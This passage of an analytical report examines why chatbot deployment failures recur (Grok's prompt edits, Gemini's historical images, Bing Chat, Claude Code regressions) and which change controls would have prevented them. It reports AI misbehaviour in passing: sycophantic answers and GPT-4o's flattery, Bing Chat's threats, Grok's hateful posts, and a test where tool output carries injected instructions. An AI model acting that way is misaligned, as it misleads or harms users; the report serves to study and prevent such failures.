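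The two studies also made different comparisons, as Murray and colleagues compared a prompt with no prompt, while Pulipaka and colleagues compared one prompt with another. Claude's prompt may have helped partly just by putting more text before the question. Tülu 3, an open model, had learned to deny true statements, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Putting sample exchanges before the question made these denials less common, even when the samples were themselves denials. The researchers do not report comparing Claude's instructions with irrelevant text of the same length, which would test whether the instructions themselves helped.

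Finally, the memory test had little room to show a change in sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast failed every sycophancy case under all three prompts. The researchers counted a case as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic, which pushes the rates towards 100%. If a new prompt cut a model's sycophantic answers from 80% to 50%, the share of failed cases would fall only from 99% to 88%.

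### How many trials a test needs

The number of trials needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. Twenty runs per phrasing were plenty to show that Haiku always denied a sum under one wording and never under another, but detecting a small decline takes many more runs.

Suppose a programming tool passes 70% of its tests with the old prompt and would pass 67% with the new one. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this drop (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the prompts are equally good (the 5% level). The standard formula for the number of independent trials per version is

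n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With these numbers,

n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,750

so the company needs about 7,500 runs in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many.

Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number, because a task that is easy or hard for both then adds no noise. What counts is the share of tasks with different results under the two prompts:

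n ≈ 7.84 × (share of tasks with different results) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 6% of tasks pass only with the old prompt and 3% pass only with the new one, the prompts give different results on 9% of tasks. The company then needs about 780 tasks, each run once with each prompt, to detect the 3-point drop in the pass rate. If success on a task were pure luck, the results would differ on about 43% of tasks, and using the same tasks for both prompts would not reduce the number of runs needed. For a model whose answers vary a lot from run to run, the share falls somewhere between these two figures.

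Repeating a small set of tasks is a poor substitute for testing more tasks. Running 100 tasks 38 times each gives 3,800 results, but they mainly show how the prompt affects those 100 tasks. Testing many lines of a prompt separately also produces false alarms. If a company removes 20 harmless lines one at a time and tests each removal at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one line will look harmful, assuming the tests are independent.

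Pulipaka and colleagues used 50 cases of each kind when they swapped general prompts, so they could reliably detect only large differences. By the same paired formula, even if only a fifth of the cases gave different results under two prompts, the difference would have to be about 18 points for an 80% chance of detection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought up irrelevant memories in 38% of cases with the ChatGPT-style prompt and 50% with the Claude-style one, a 12-point difference that could be chance or a real effect.

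Running more trials can't make up for a missing type of task. Suppose the new prompt harms only tasks that resume old work, cutting their pass rate from 70% to 40%. If these tasks are a tenth of the suite, the overall rate drops by 3 points, and the company needs the 3,750 trials per version to detect the drop. If it tests these tasks separately, about 40 trials per version are enough. If the suite contains none of them, the expected difference is zero, and more trials will only make the company more confident that the prompt is harmless.

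### What tests before release can miss

Many tests, including those by Murray and colleagues and McCauley and colleagues, use only one message from the user. The evidence on longer conversations is mixed. Mu and colleagues tried to distract a small Llama model from its system prompt with 5, 10 or 20 examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation. The model followed the system prompt less well when the examples were spread over several turns than when they all came in one message, and adding more examples made this worse only when they were spread out. However, Pulipaka and colleagues put 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations and got failure rates close to those for questions asked on their own.

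The difference may come from what the earlier turns contained. Mu's conversations showed the model doing something other than its assigned task, which gave it a pattern to continue. In the memory study, the stored facts that caused the problem were present from the start, so the conversation added less. Neither study reproduced a long quarrel like those with Bing Chat.

Live text from other people is also hard to test in advance. The nearest equivalent in these studies is a set of tests by McCauley and colleagues in which a tool, such as an email reader, returns text containing an instruction the user did not give. Good results in direct conflicts between the system prompt and the user did not guarantee good results in these tests. The models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of direct conflicts but kept to the user's request in 69.6% of the tool tests.

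The researchers wrote those hidden instructions in advance, but on X, users who see Grok give one strange reply can ask for more like it. A company can replay saved threads, as xAI did after the July failure, but these do not include later news or users' reactions to the new version.

Recent changes can also interact, as may have happened in Claude Code's prompt. To measure how two lines interact, a company has to test four versions of the prompt, with neither line, each line alone, and both together. Detecting a 3-point interaction at the pass rates in the earlier example takes about twice as many trials per version, or roughly 30,000 in total. A company can instead test only the combination it is about to release, but that result no longer applies once another part of the product changes.

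## Why deployment failures recur across companies

Microsoft, Google, xAI and Anthropic have different products and owners, yet each has had a public failure that the company or its critics traced to the prompts or deployment around the model. There are several possible explanations. Prompts may be so easy to edit that they get little review. Rules in ordinary language may interact in ways that nobody can check. Companies may keep using prompts to patch faults left by training, and the patches accumulate. They may learn too little from one another's failures. Their owners and staff may want the chatbot to give particular answers. The failures may also have no cause specific to chatbots, since live software tends to break when somebody changes it.

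### Changes to live systems

Roughly 70% of Google's outages come from changes to a live system, according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a Google book on how the company keeps its services running. *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of Google post-mortems from 2010 to 2017, found that new versions of programs triggered 37% of outages, configuration changes 31%, and hardware only 2%. A system prompt is much like configuration, which is the settings and data that a program reads when it runs.

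The share differs between companies. *Incidents*, an analysis of outages elsewhere, found that changes were the most common trigger but caused only about a third of the harm to customers. That figure weights each outage by its impact, so it is not directly comparable with Google's. In *Reading postmortems*, the programmer Luu says that configuration bugs, not code bugs, are the most common cause of really bad outages.

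Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had an outage that closely resembles Grok's failure of July 2025. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight's program for sending orders to the stock exchanges contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 engineers moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (an on-off setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

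On August 1, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. During the emergency, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

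Google's outage of June 12, 2025 began with code that the company had released gradually, region by region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes parts of it. On May 29 Google had added the code to the program that checks whether each request to its cloud services is within the customer's limits. The faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, so it never ran during the release. Two weeks later a policy change with blank fields entered the system, which copied it around the world within seconds. The program could not handle the blanks and crashed everywhere.

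Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported that on November 18 a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The query produced a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors, and the duplicates pushed the file over a fixed size limit. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes because operators of harmful bots change their tactics quickly. The software that read the file crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes, which analyses internet outages, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on December 5. Cloudflare later named a control flag in its global configuration system as a factor in a further outage, presumably that one.

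In the three cases with detailed reports, a small change affected older code written on the assumption that no such change would happen. Knight's flag activated a function that the firm had abandoned in 2003, Google's blank fields reached code that expected values, and Cloudflare's new permissions affected a query written when it could see only one database. Google and Cloudflare then spread the bad data to every machine before anyone could see its effect on a few. xAI's update of July 7, 2025 followed the same pattern when it exposed every public reply to Grok's old instructions.

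### Errors that set off no alarm

Once a change is live, errors are harder to detect in a language model than in ordinary software. A program often crashes when it receives a value it cannot handle, and monitoring software can count those crashes. A language model that receives a bad instruction still writes an answer, which the monitoring software records as a success.

An incident in February 2026 shows that this difference depends on the type of fault, not on whether the product uses AI. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a configuration change had overloaded the safety filter that serves all Gemini models. Companies that use Gemini through Google's cloud received error messages. An automatic alarm went off after 17 minutes, and engineers restored the old configuration in under two hours. The filter is part of the deployment layer, like a system prompt, but this fault made it stop working.

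| Failure | What users noticed | Time until the company ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Error messages | 40 minutes in some regions, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one |
| Gemini safety filter, February 2026 | Error messages | 2 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Error pages | 3 hours for most traffic |
| Grok, July 2025 | Offensive posts | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, length limit | Somewhat worse programming | 4 days |
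| Claude Code, discarded reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |

Six cases chosen because they became public cannot establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if companies find faults mainly by counting errors. Google's engineers were working on the June outage within two minutes and found the cause within ten, while Anthropic took more than a week to find out why Claude Code had become forgetful.

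Conventional software can fail quietly too. Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of its software, which did not crash on November 18. Instead, it gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them as bots, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away real people without showing an error. Even explicit warnings don't help if nobody treats them as warnings. Before the stock market opened on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order program and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

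Failure after a change is therefore normal for any large online service, but this doesn't explain why the changes to chatbots were harmful or why tests didn't catch them.

### Cheap edits and light review

If prompts cause failures because they are easy to edit, we would expect them to have fewer tests and records than ordinary code, and most harmful edits to have skipped review.

Open-source projects offer some evidence on the first point. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects on GitHub. These were established projects, each with at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), ten contributors and six months of activity. Programmers on GitHub attach a message to each set of changes. Of the 931 messages the researchers checked, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were no more specific than "Update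 prompts" or "Tweak prompts". The other 62, under 7% of the total, explained what had changed or why.

The researchers also wanted to run the old and new prompts side by side in the 101 projects that had documented their prompt changes, but they could do so in only seven. Most of the others lacked test cases for the parts of the program that used a language model, or built their prompts from databases and user input that outsiders did not have.

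These figures suggest poor record-keeping, but the study did not measure how often the same programmers documented or tested changes to their code. A single message may also cover a large change that only slightly involved the prompt. The data end in August 2024, and the projects were mostly applications built on other companies' models, so the figures are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google handle their own prompts.

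Small edits can also get through because developers avoid calling them launches. According to Google, when operations staff demand a review before every launch, developers tend to start having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates". A one-sentence change to a prompt is easy to describe as one of these.

The known failures fit the explanation less well. The edits to Grok in February and May 2025 do fit, since one employee made the first without asking anyone and the second bypassed xAI's review. But Anthropic tested the length limit for weeks. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning was in ordinary code and got past several human and automated reviews. OpenAI gave the sycophantic version of GPT-4o the full set of checks for a new model. And if Solana's sources are right, Google's team spent about half its engineering time on the system that made Gemini's pictures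 diverse.

Because prompts are easy to edit, companies edit them more often, which could cause more failures than model updates do even if each edit is safer. Suppose that 1% of a company's prompt edits do serious harm, compared with 5% of its model updates. If it makes 100 prompt edits and five model updates a year, it can expect one failure a year from prompt edits and one every four years from model updates. Companies do not publish the numbers needed to tell whether this example is realistic.

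### Rules without a compiler

Programmers usually run their code through a compiler, which translates it for the computer and rejects some mistakes, such as references to things that do not exist. No such tool rejects a prompt that contains incompatible instructions, so contradictions are likely to enter prompts during ordinary editing and remain there.

Tafreshipour and colleagues found prompts whose instructions contradicted each other after an edit. One prompt for writing books required chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", and a developer later added "Keep it short!" In another, someone reduced the chunk size for writing code from 400 lines to 150 but left the final line, which still called for the next 400. The researchers used a language model to compare the old and new versions of each prompt, and two of them reviewed the 205 changes it flagged. They confirmed 15 inconsistencies,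 eight of which were contradictory instructions. The rest were mostly misplaced markers or labels that no longer matched the text.

Fifteen out of 1,262 is about 1.2%, though the true share may be higher because people checked only the flagged cases. More than nine in ten of the language model's warnings were wrong, which shows why nobody has a compiler for prompts. Patsakis and colleagues also got false alarms from PromptLint, a program that checks prompts against fixed rules. Its rule for detecting passwords and keys flagged four of their 407 prompts, but none of the four contained any, only instructions for handling them. Another rule flagged inconsistent terminology in 81% of the prompts, and an editor who sees that warning so often will soon ignore it.

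However, compilers did not prevent the conventional outages. Part of the Cloudflare software that crashed was written in Rust, a language with an unusually strict compiler, and Knight's order program was valid code that did what it was written to do. A compiler checks whether a program is well formed, and a well-formed program can still omit a case its author didn't think of. Similarly, the rule that probably spoiled Gemini's historical pictures was clear and consistent but lacked an exception, which a check for contradictions would not have found.

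The claim about interactions has better support than the one about compilers. Geng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o and Anthropic's account of the length limit both point to interactions. Ordinary programs have them too, as Knight found, and an engineer who knows which input causes a crash can usually reproduce the crash. But a bad combination of instructions may spoil only a few answers in a hundred, and different ones each time.

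### Patches for faults left by training

A company can try to correct unwanted model behavior by retraining the model or by adding a sentence to the prompt, which is far quicker. Anthropic writes that each model behaves slightly differently and that it spends time before every release adjusting the software around the model. Anthropic's length limit was one such adjustment. OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex and xAI's instruction that Grok should not adopt Musk's views look like similar adjustments. The diversity instructions for image generators were partly a response to models that drew mostly white people.

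Prompts grow over time, as they would if patches accumulated. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that 30.1% of the prompt changes they classified were additions and 8.8% were removals. The part developers changed most was the instructions and constraints that guide a model through its task, which they added about four times as often as they removed.

Anthropic's published prompts show the same tendency. Patsakis and colleagues' figures for total and net change imply that an average revision of the prompt for Claude's Sonnet models added about 840 words and removed about 480. For the Opus models, it added about 1,000 and removed about 420.

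But prompts also grow because products do more. Of the 62 messages in the GitHub study that explained a prompt change, 40 were about the program's particular task, while only three concerned a new model or other technology and two concerned invented answers. This seems to count against the idea that prompt changes are patches, but the task category is loose. It includes the message "Improve prompt to help query correct column", which sounds like a response to a model that kept choosing the wrong column. The researchers also estimated that about 60% of prompt changes came with new features, but the automatic classifier they used to sort the changes was only 51% accurate.

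Nor does accumulation have to continue. Anthropic later cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt because newer models worked better with less.

Companies do patch models with prompts, and some of the patches have backfired. There is less evidence that an accumulation of old patches causes failures. Grok's dormant instructions are the best example of old text doing harm, and they resemble Power Peg, code that had sat unused on Knight's servers for nine years. But xAI has not explained why it first wrote those instructions, so they may not have been patches.

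### Few lessons from other companies

OpenAI warned in October 2023 that automatically rewriting image requests could change their meaning. Four months later, Gemini was drawing Black and Asian soldiers in the German army of 1943. One explanation is that companies learn little from their rivals' failures, either because the published accounts lack detail or because the failures seem peculiar to the company involved. A competitor could easily have read xAI's May 2025 account as a story about Elon Musk's company rather than about who is allowed to edit a prompt.

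Operators of conventional services publish much more detail about their outages than most chatbot companies do, yet similar outages still happen, so thin accounts may not be the main reason failures recur. In June 2025 Google explained how faulty configuration data had spread worldwide in seconds and crashed the program that read it. Cloudflare had a similar outage that November. It published an account with minute-by-minute times and the faulty database query, and had another outage within three weeks. Such reports have surely helped some engineers prevent outages, but there is no record of the outages they prevented.

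Companies also fail to learn from their own incidents, even though they have all the details. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a checklist item. According to the SEC, it did not consider whether its other systems might also send mistaken orders, and it generally limited its responses to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring". xAI's promise in May 2025 to control employees' prompt edits was similarly narrow. This suggests that more openness between companies would help less than one might hope.

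Chatbot companies seem to borrow parts of their system prompts from each other. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the prompt for CodeBuddy, a programming assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, also appears in the prompt for Cline, an open-source tool. The prompts for Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant overlap by 40%, and both include a warning about instructions hidden in web pages. The researchers do not claim to know who copied whom, and most of these prompts are unofficial copies. If developers do reuse each other's instructions, they do not find out what problem a line was meant to solve or what problems it caused. No known public failure has come from a borrowed line.

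### Owners and staff who want a particular answer

Knight bought billions of dollars' worth of shares by accident. A chatbot is different because it produces statements, and the people who control it may care a great deal about their content. If this explains the failures, we would expect the harmful edits to be deliberate, concern disputed subjects, and favour the views or interests of the people in charge.

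Grok fits this description well. The February edit shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, the May edit promoted a claim that Musk had often repeated, and the public lines of July 2025 moved Grok's political answers to the right. Gemini fits it in part, since Google wanted varied pictures of people, but not in the historical scenes that caused the outcry. Review is unlikely to stop such edits when the reviewers share the aim behind them or work for the person who has it.

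xAI denied that Musk had any part in the February edit and did not say who was behind the one in May, so the motive is an inference from the content. The explanation also becomes empty if it is stated too broadly. Every system prompt exists because an operator wants certain answers. The staff of the imaginary library wanted a clear yes or no, and Microsoft wanted Bing Chat to be entertaining. Only the narrower version, about steering disputed subjects, distinguishes some failures from others, and it has no bearing on Claude Code or on Bing Chat's threats. Since its clearest examples all come from xAI, it does more to explain why one company failed repeatedly than why several companies failed.

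### The missing count of harmless changes

A sceptic could argue that the recurrence needs no explanation, because companies change their prompts all the time and the public hears only about the few changes that go badly wrong.

Google's figure of 70% is the share of outages caused by changes, so it does not show how often a change causes an outage. A company that made 10,000 changes a year and had ten outages, seven of them caused by changes, would have the same figure, even though only 0.07% of its changes caused an outage. Google's breakdown also does not show whether configuration changes are safer than new versions of programs. Configuration changes caused slightly fewer outages, but the table does not give how many changes of each kind Google made.

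Neither post-mortems nor the GitHub study is enough to calculate what share of chatbot changes cause harm. Post-mortems describe harmful changes without counting the harmless ones. The GitHub study counts changes, but the researchers could run too few of the prompts to tell how many changes did harm.

Anthropic's archive is the closest thing to a record of both. Patsakis and colleagues compared releases from July 2024 to May 2026, which contain 19 revisions of the prompts for Claude's Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic blamed none of these revisions in its two post-mortems. But the sample is small. If 15% of such revisions did serious harm, 19 harmless ones in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. The Sonnet and Opus revisions probably also shared much of their wording, which makes the effective sample smaller than 19. The archive also omits the prompts for Claude Code, which contained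 the harmful line.

The sceptic can also point out that companies find deployment faults easier to admit than model faults. A company can say it has deleted a bad line from a prompt, but if it blames the model, it has to explain what it trained the model on and why the model is still in use. xAI therefore had good reason to describe the cause of July's posts as "independent of the underlying language model". This bias would add failures to the list that do not belong there. But companies do not always settle on the easier explanation. OpenAI at first blamed a system message for GPT-4o's flattery, then changed its explanation to training. Some cases are also supported by evidence from outside the company. Users saw the February instruction in Grok's own output, and the New York Times measured the effect of July's public prompt lines by running the old and new prompts itself. Bing Chat should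 probably come off the list, because nobody has shown that its instructions caused its hostility.

Even the better-documented failures do not have a single cause in common.

| Failure | Explanation that fits best | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | One employee could edit the prompt alone | Unpredictable rules, since the line probably worked as intended |
| Gemini's historical pictures | A correction for skewed pictures that lacked an exception | Light review, if Solana's sources are right |
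| Grok's dormant instructions, July 2025 | Old text left in the code | A wish for particular answers, since xAI reactivated them by accident |
| Claude Code's length limit | A patch for a wordy model that interacted with other lines | Light review, since Anthropic tested it for weeks |

"Deployment failure" describes where something went wrong, not why. In all these cases, as in the outages at Google and Cloudflare, a change went to all users before anyone had tested the behaviour it damaged. That is common enough in software to make further failures likely. The reasons nobody had tested that behaviour differed. In February 2025 the xAI employee asked nobody to review the edit, while at Anthropic many people reviewed the length limit but measured the wrong things.

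## Which change controls would have prevented which failures

Companies have several controls for catching a bad prompt or setting before it reaches everyone, most of them borrowed from ordinary software. These controls address either people who skip the rules or faults that nobody intended. Much depends on how a control works in detail, since xAI had a review process, Anthropic had tests and Microsoft had a limited release, and all three still had public failures.

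### Before a change goes live

A version history stores each edit to a prompt or setting with its author, date and reason. Investigators can then see what changed just before a fault appeared and restore the earlier text. This works only if the live product loads its prompt from the history, because an edit made directly in the live system leaves no entry. Each prompt also needs a named owner who knows why each line is there and can order its removal. In the library example, the owner would know that the children's quiz ended long ago and that nobody needs the pirate voice.

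Second-person approval means that someone other than the author has to accept an edit. A company can enforce it by setting up its release software to reject any version without a recorded approval, and by tying each approval to the exact text so that any later change cancels it. A written rule alone can fail. Engadget reported that whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 had circumvented xAI's review.

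Reviewers also need to see the complete text the model will receive, before and after the change. A reviewer who sees only the library's new line about clear yes-or-no answers cannot tell that it clashes with a website that has no rule about pet dogs. The same applies to changes in the code that assembles the prompt. Comparing the two assembled prompts would have shown eleven extra instructions in Grok's July update, while the code itself may have looked harmless.

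An evaluation suite runs the same tasks on the old and new versions of the prompt so that a company can compare the results. The company has to run it on each model that will receive the prompt, because models react differently to the same line. If the new version does worse, ablations can show which line is responsible. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* recommends repeating the tests after any update to the prompt or to the context in which the company uses it. A new model or search tool can change the effect of an old instruction, so a prompt may need testing even when nobody has edited it.

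The test suite should include requests that a new rule should not affect as well as those it is meant to change. Past failures, including other companies', are a good source of tests. Examples include a long argument with a user, a request for an image of a German soldier in 1943, a hostile thread on X, and a programming session resumed after a break.

Testing the exact public build means using the same model, prompt, settings and harness that customers get. Staff often use a version with unfinished features, which can hide a fault or create one that customers never see. Engineers can check that the tested and live versions match by comparing their fingerprints, short codes that change whenever the underlying text does.

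Deleting dormant instructions is easier than guarding them, and the version history keeps a copy of any line removed from the live code. The main risk is that a line that looks unused still serves some rare case. Engineers can log for a few weeks whether any request loads the line, and delete it if none does.

### During and after release

In a staged rollout, a company gives the new version to a random share of users, perhaps 1%, and leaves everyone else on the old one. If no fault appears, the company widens the share to 10% and then to everyone. Assigning whole users is better than assigning single messages, because some faults build up over a conversation.

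The users who still have the old version also serve as a comparison group. If users are getting pickier, complaints will rise in both groups, but if the new version is worse, complaints will rise more in the group that has it.

Live monitoring has to check the content of replies as well as count error messages. Classifiers can flag hate speech, a count can show that a phrase has suddenly become common, and people can read a random sample. When monitoring finds a fault, fast rollback lets someone on duty restore the last approved version with one command, without first asking a manager. In July 2025 xAI left Grok running for hours after noticing its bad replies.

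Rollback also requires a good earlier version. Bing Chat and Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people were new features, so Microsoft and Google had no earlier version to restore and could only restrict the features or switch them off.

With automatic publication, the release software posts a prompt publicly in the same step that puts it into use. This keeps the public copy current, but the company also has to publish any instructions that its code adds later. The company would have to leave out personal details and retrieved documents.

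### A rollout in numbers

Suppose that a new prompt makes 1 in 10,000 replies seriously wrong. The chance that n replies contain no fault is 0.9999 to the power of n, which falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

So a company that monitors 30,000 replies has a 95% chance that at least one of them is faulty. On average, three will be.

The company learns of the fault only if its monitoring software detects one of the faulty replies. If the software detects half of them, the company needs about 60,000 replies for the same 95% chance, and if it detects none, monitoring won't reveal the fault however many replies there are. Software that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good replies will also flag about 30 in a batch of 30,000, and someone has to read all the flagged replies to find the three faulty ones.

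The table compares two ways of releasing this prompt in a product that gives 10 million replies a day. It assumes that the company's software checks every reply made with the new prompt and recognises every fault, and that the company takes three hours to respond after finding one.

| | 1% of traffic | 100% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 30,000 replies | 7.2 hours | 4.3 minutes |
| Faulty replies by then, on average | 3 | 3 |
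| Further faulty replies in the next three hours | About 1 | 125 |
| Faulty replies in a full day if nobody notices | 10 | 1,000 |

A company finds a fault sooner if it releases a change to all users at once, but far more people are exposed to the fault while the company responds. The slower the company is to notice or respond, the more it gains from releasing the change to a small group first.

A rollout stage can also be too short. Seven hours that begin at 11 PM in California cover a different mix of users from seven hours in the afternoon. Faults that appear only in long conversations or after a session has been idle take time to show up, however many replies the company collects, which is why Anthropic promised waiting periods as well as gradual release. To detect a small decline in quality, the company needs thousands of results from each version, not one bad reply.

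### Eight failures and eight controls

The ratings below are this report's own judgment, based on published accounts from companies, reporters and researchers. "Would have stopped" means the control would very probably have protected most of the users who encountered the fault. "Might have" means the outcome depends on something uncertain, such as whether anyone would have thought of the right test. Each rating assumes the company adds only that control, runs it well and lets nobody bypass it.

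Controls before release:

| Failure | Version history and owner | Enforced approval | Evaluations and ablations | Exact public build | Deletion of dormant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Would not | Would not | Might have | Would not | Would not |
| Gemini, 2024 | Would not | Would not | Might have | Would not | Would not |
| Grok, February 2025 | Would not | Would have stopped | Might have | Would not | Would not |
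| Grok, May 2025 | Would not | Would have stopped | Would have stopped | Would not | Would not |
| Grok, July 2025 | Would not | Might have | Might have | Might have | Would have stopped |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Would not | Would not | Might have | Would not | Would not |
| Claude Code, discarded reasoning | Would not | Would not | Might have | Might have | Would not |
| Claude Code, length limit | Would not | Would not | Would have stopped | Would not | Would not |

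Controls during and after release:

| Failure | Staged rollout | Monitoring and rollback | Automatic publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Would not | Might have | Would not |
| Gemini, 2024 | Might have | Might have | Might have |
| Grok, February 2025 | Might have | Would not | Might have |
| Grok, May 2025 | Would have stopped | Would have stopped | Might have |
| Grok, July 2025 | Might have | Would have stopped | Might have |
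| Claude Code, lower effort | Might have | Would not | Would not |
| Claude Code, discarded reasoning | Might have | Might have | Would not |
| Claude Code, length limit | Might have | Would not | Would not |

A version history is rated "would not" throughout because recording an edit does not prevent it. xAI probably had some record already, since it gave the time of the May edit as about 3:15 AM. A version history is still useful after a failure, because rollback requires the earlier text and an investigation is much slower without dates.

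Bing Chat's leaked rules contained no instruction to be hostile, so a second person reviewing them would have found little to object to, and publishing them would not have helped. Microsoft staged the release, first in India and then with selected testers, but a few testers, including a newspaper columnist, were enough to make the failure famous. Microsoft might have found the problem by testing twenty-turn conversations or searches that returned articles about the chatbot itself, or if someone had read Deepa Gupta's complaint and passed it on.

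For Gemini, a few historical requests in the evaluation suite would have revealed the errors, but only if someone had thought to include them. Approval would not have prevented the failure, because a large team worked on the feature and, if Solana's sources are right, had heard a warning about it. The outcry came almost three weeks after launch, so a short trial with 1% of users could have ended without a complaint. Publishing the rewriter's instructions might have led someone to point out the missing exception, unless the rewriter was a trained model with no readable rule.

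The February edit to Grok is the clearest case for requiring approval. The employee made it without asking anyone, and xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, so a colleague would probably have rejected it. Monitoring would have helped little, because an answer that leaves out Musk looks like any other answer. An evaluation suite would have caught the line only if it included a question about who spreads misinformation.

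Grok's fault in May was the easiest to catch because it appeared in answers to ordinary questions. Even if only a tenth of replies had mentioned South Africa, 50 everyday test questions would have had a 99.5% chance of producing at least one such reply. A count of the phrase "white genocide" in live replies would also have risen clearly. But these controls work only if nobody can bypass them, and someone able to get around xAI's review might have skipped its tests and staged rollout too.

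In July, deleting the eleven old instructions would have left nothing for the code update to reactivate. Monitoring could also have ended the failure early, because a hate-speech classifier can recognise praise of Hitler. Approval might have helped if the reviewer had seen the assembled prompt. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI had added unspecified checks to its code review process after the May failure. Tests of the exact public build would have included the old instructions, but they would have needed threads as hostile as the real ones to expose the failure.

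Anthropic chose a lower effort setting for Claude Code even though tests had shown a small loss of quality. Requiring approval would not have prevented the change, because the company had already decided that the loss was acceptable. Separate results for hard tasks, or a trial that measured how many users switched back to high effort, might have changed that decision.

Several human reviewers missed the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning. A test that resumed a session after more than an hour would probably have exposed it, but only in a version where the bug was visible. Anthropic found during its investigation that the bug was not visible in most sessions of the public build. Monitoring might have worked better, because engineers can count how often the servers reprocess a conversation without judging whether an answer is good.

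The best-supported rating in the tables is the one for evaluations of the length limit, because Anthropic found the harm when it ran a broader set of tests on the same prompt line. Running those tests before April 16 would have caught it. Reviewers had already seen the line, and a drop of this size is too small for someone reading live answers to notice. Publishing the prompt would have added little because outsiders were already extracting Claude Code's prompts from each release.

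No single control would certainly have prevented Bing Chat's hostility, Gemini's historical errors, the lower effort setting or the discarded reasoning. Preventing each one required someone to look for a particular behaviour, or to give it more weight than the company did. The Grok failures were easier to prevent because they involved an edit one person made alone, old text nobody needed, or plainly unacceptable replies.

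### What the controls cannot do

Requiring approval does not stop a change that the company's owner wants. The ratings for February and May rely on xAI's account that employees acted without permission. If an executive had asked for those edits, a second employee would probably have approved them, and the ratings would change from "would have stopped" to "would not". Automatic publication is more useful in that case, because outsiders could see the edit and criticise it, as reporters did with Grok's "politically incorrect" lines.

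Urgent fixes need a faster process. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, and weeks of testing would have delayed the fix too long. But anyone who wants to avoid review can claim that a change is urgent. A company can limit this abuse by letting one person on duty restore an approved version or switch a feature off, while still requiring a second person for new wording. It can also make emergency text expire after a day unless it passes the normal tests. Restoring an old version can also be risky. Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse by removing working code.

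Review also delays good changes. Suppose a product sends 10 million replies a day, 1 in every 1,000 has a known fault, and testing delays the fix by three days. Users will receive 30,000 more faulty replies in that time. The bad prompt in the rollout example would cause only a thousand a day at full release, so a company that tests every edit for as long as possible may do more harm than one that tests less.

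The number of answers an edit affects is a better guide to how much testing it needs than the edit's length. The line that harmed Claude Code was only two sentences long. A line that affects every answer, such as a rule about tone or length, should get the full set of tests, while a corrected support address may need only a second reader. Companies will sometimes misjudge how many answers an edit affects, as the library would if it treated its new sentence as a small matter of style.

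### What outsiders require

Companies mostly choose their own controls. Four recent official texts set requirements for advanced AI models or for the companies that sell them, but none creates a general duty to report system prompt edits.

| Text | Who it covers | Does the company have to hand over the system prompt? | Does an edit trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing guidance, December 2025 | Sellers of language models to federal agencies, through their contracts | Only if the agency asks | Only if the contract says so |
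| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it, for models with systemic risk | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Only if it materially weakens the case that the risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | No | Not expressly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | No | Not expressly |

The US guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency may request more, including system prompts, if it thinks the planned use calls for it. If the seller did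 not develop the model, the agency can also ask what prompts, filters or training the seller has added.

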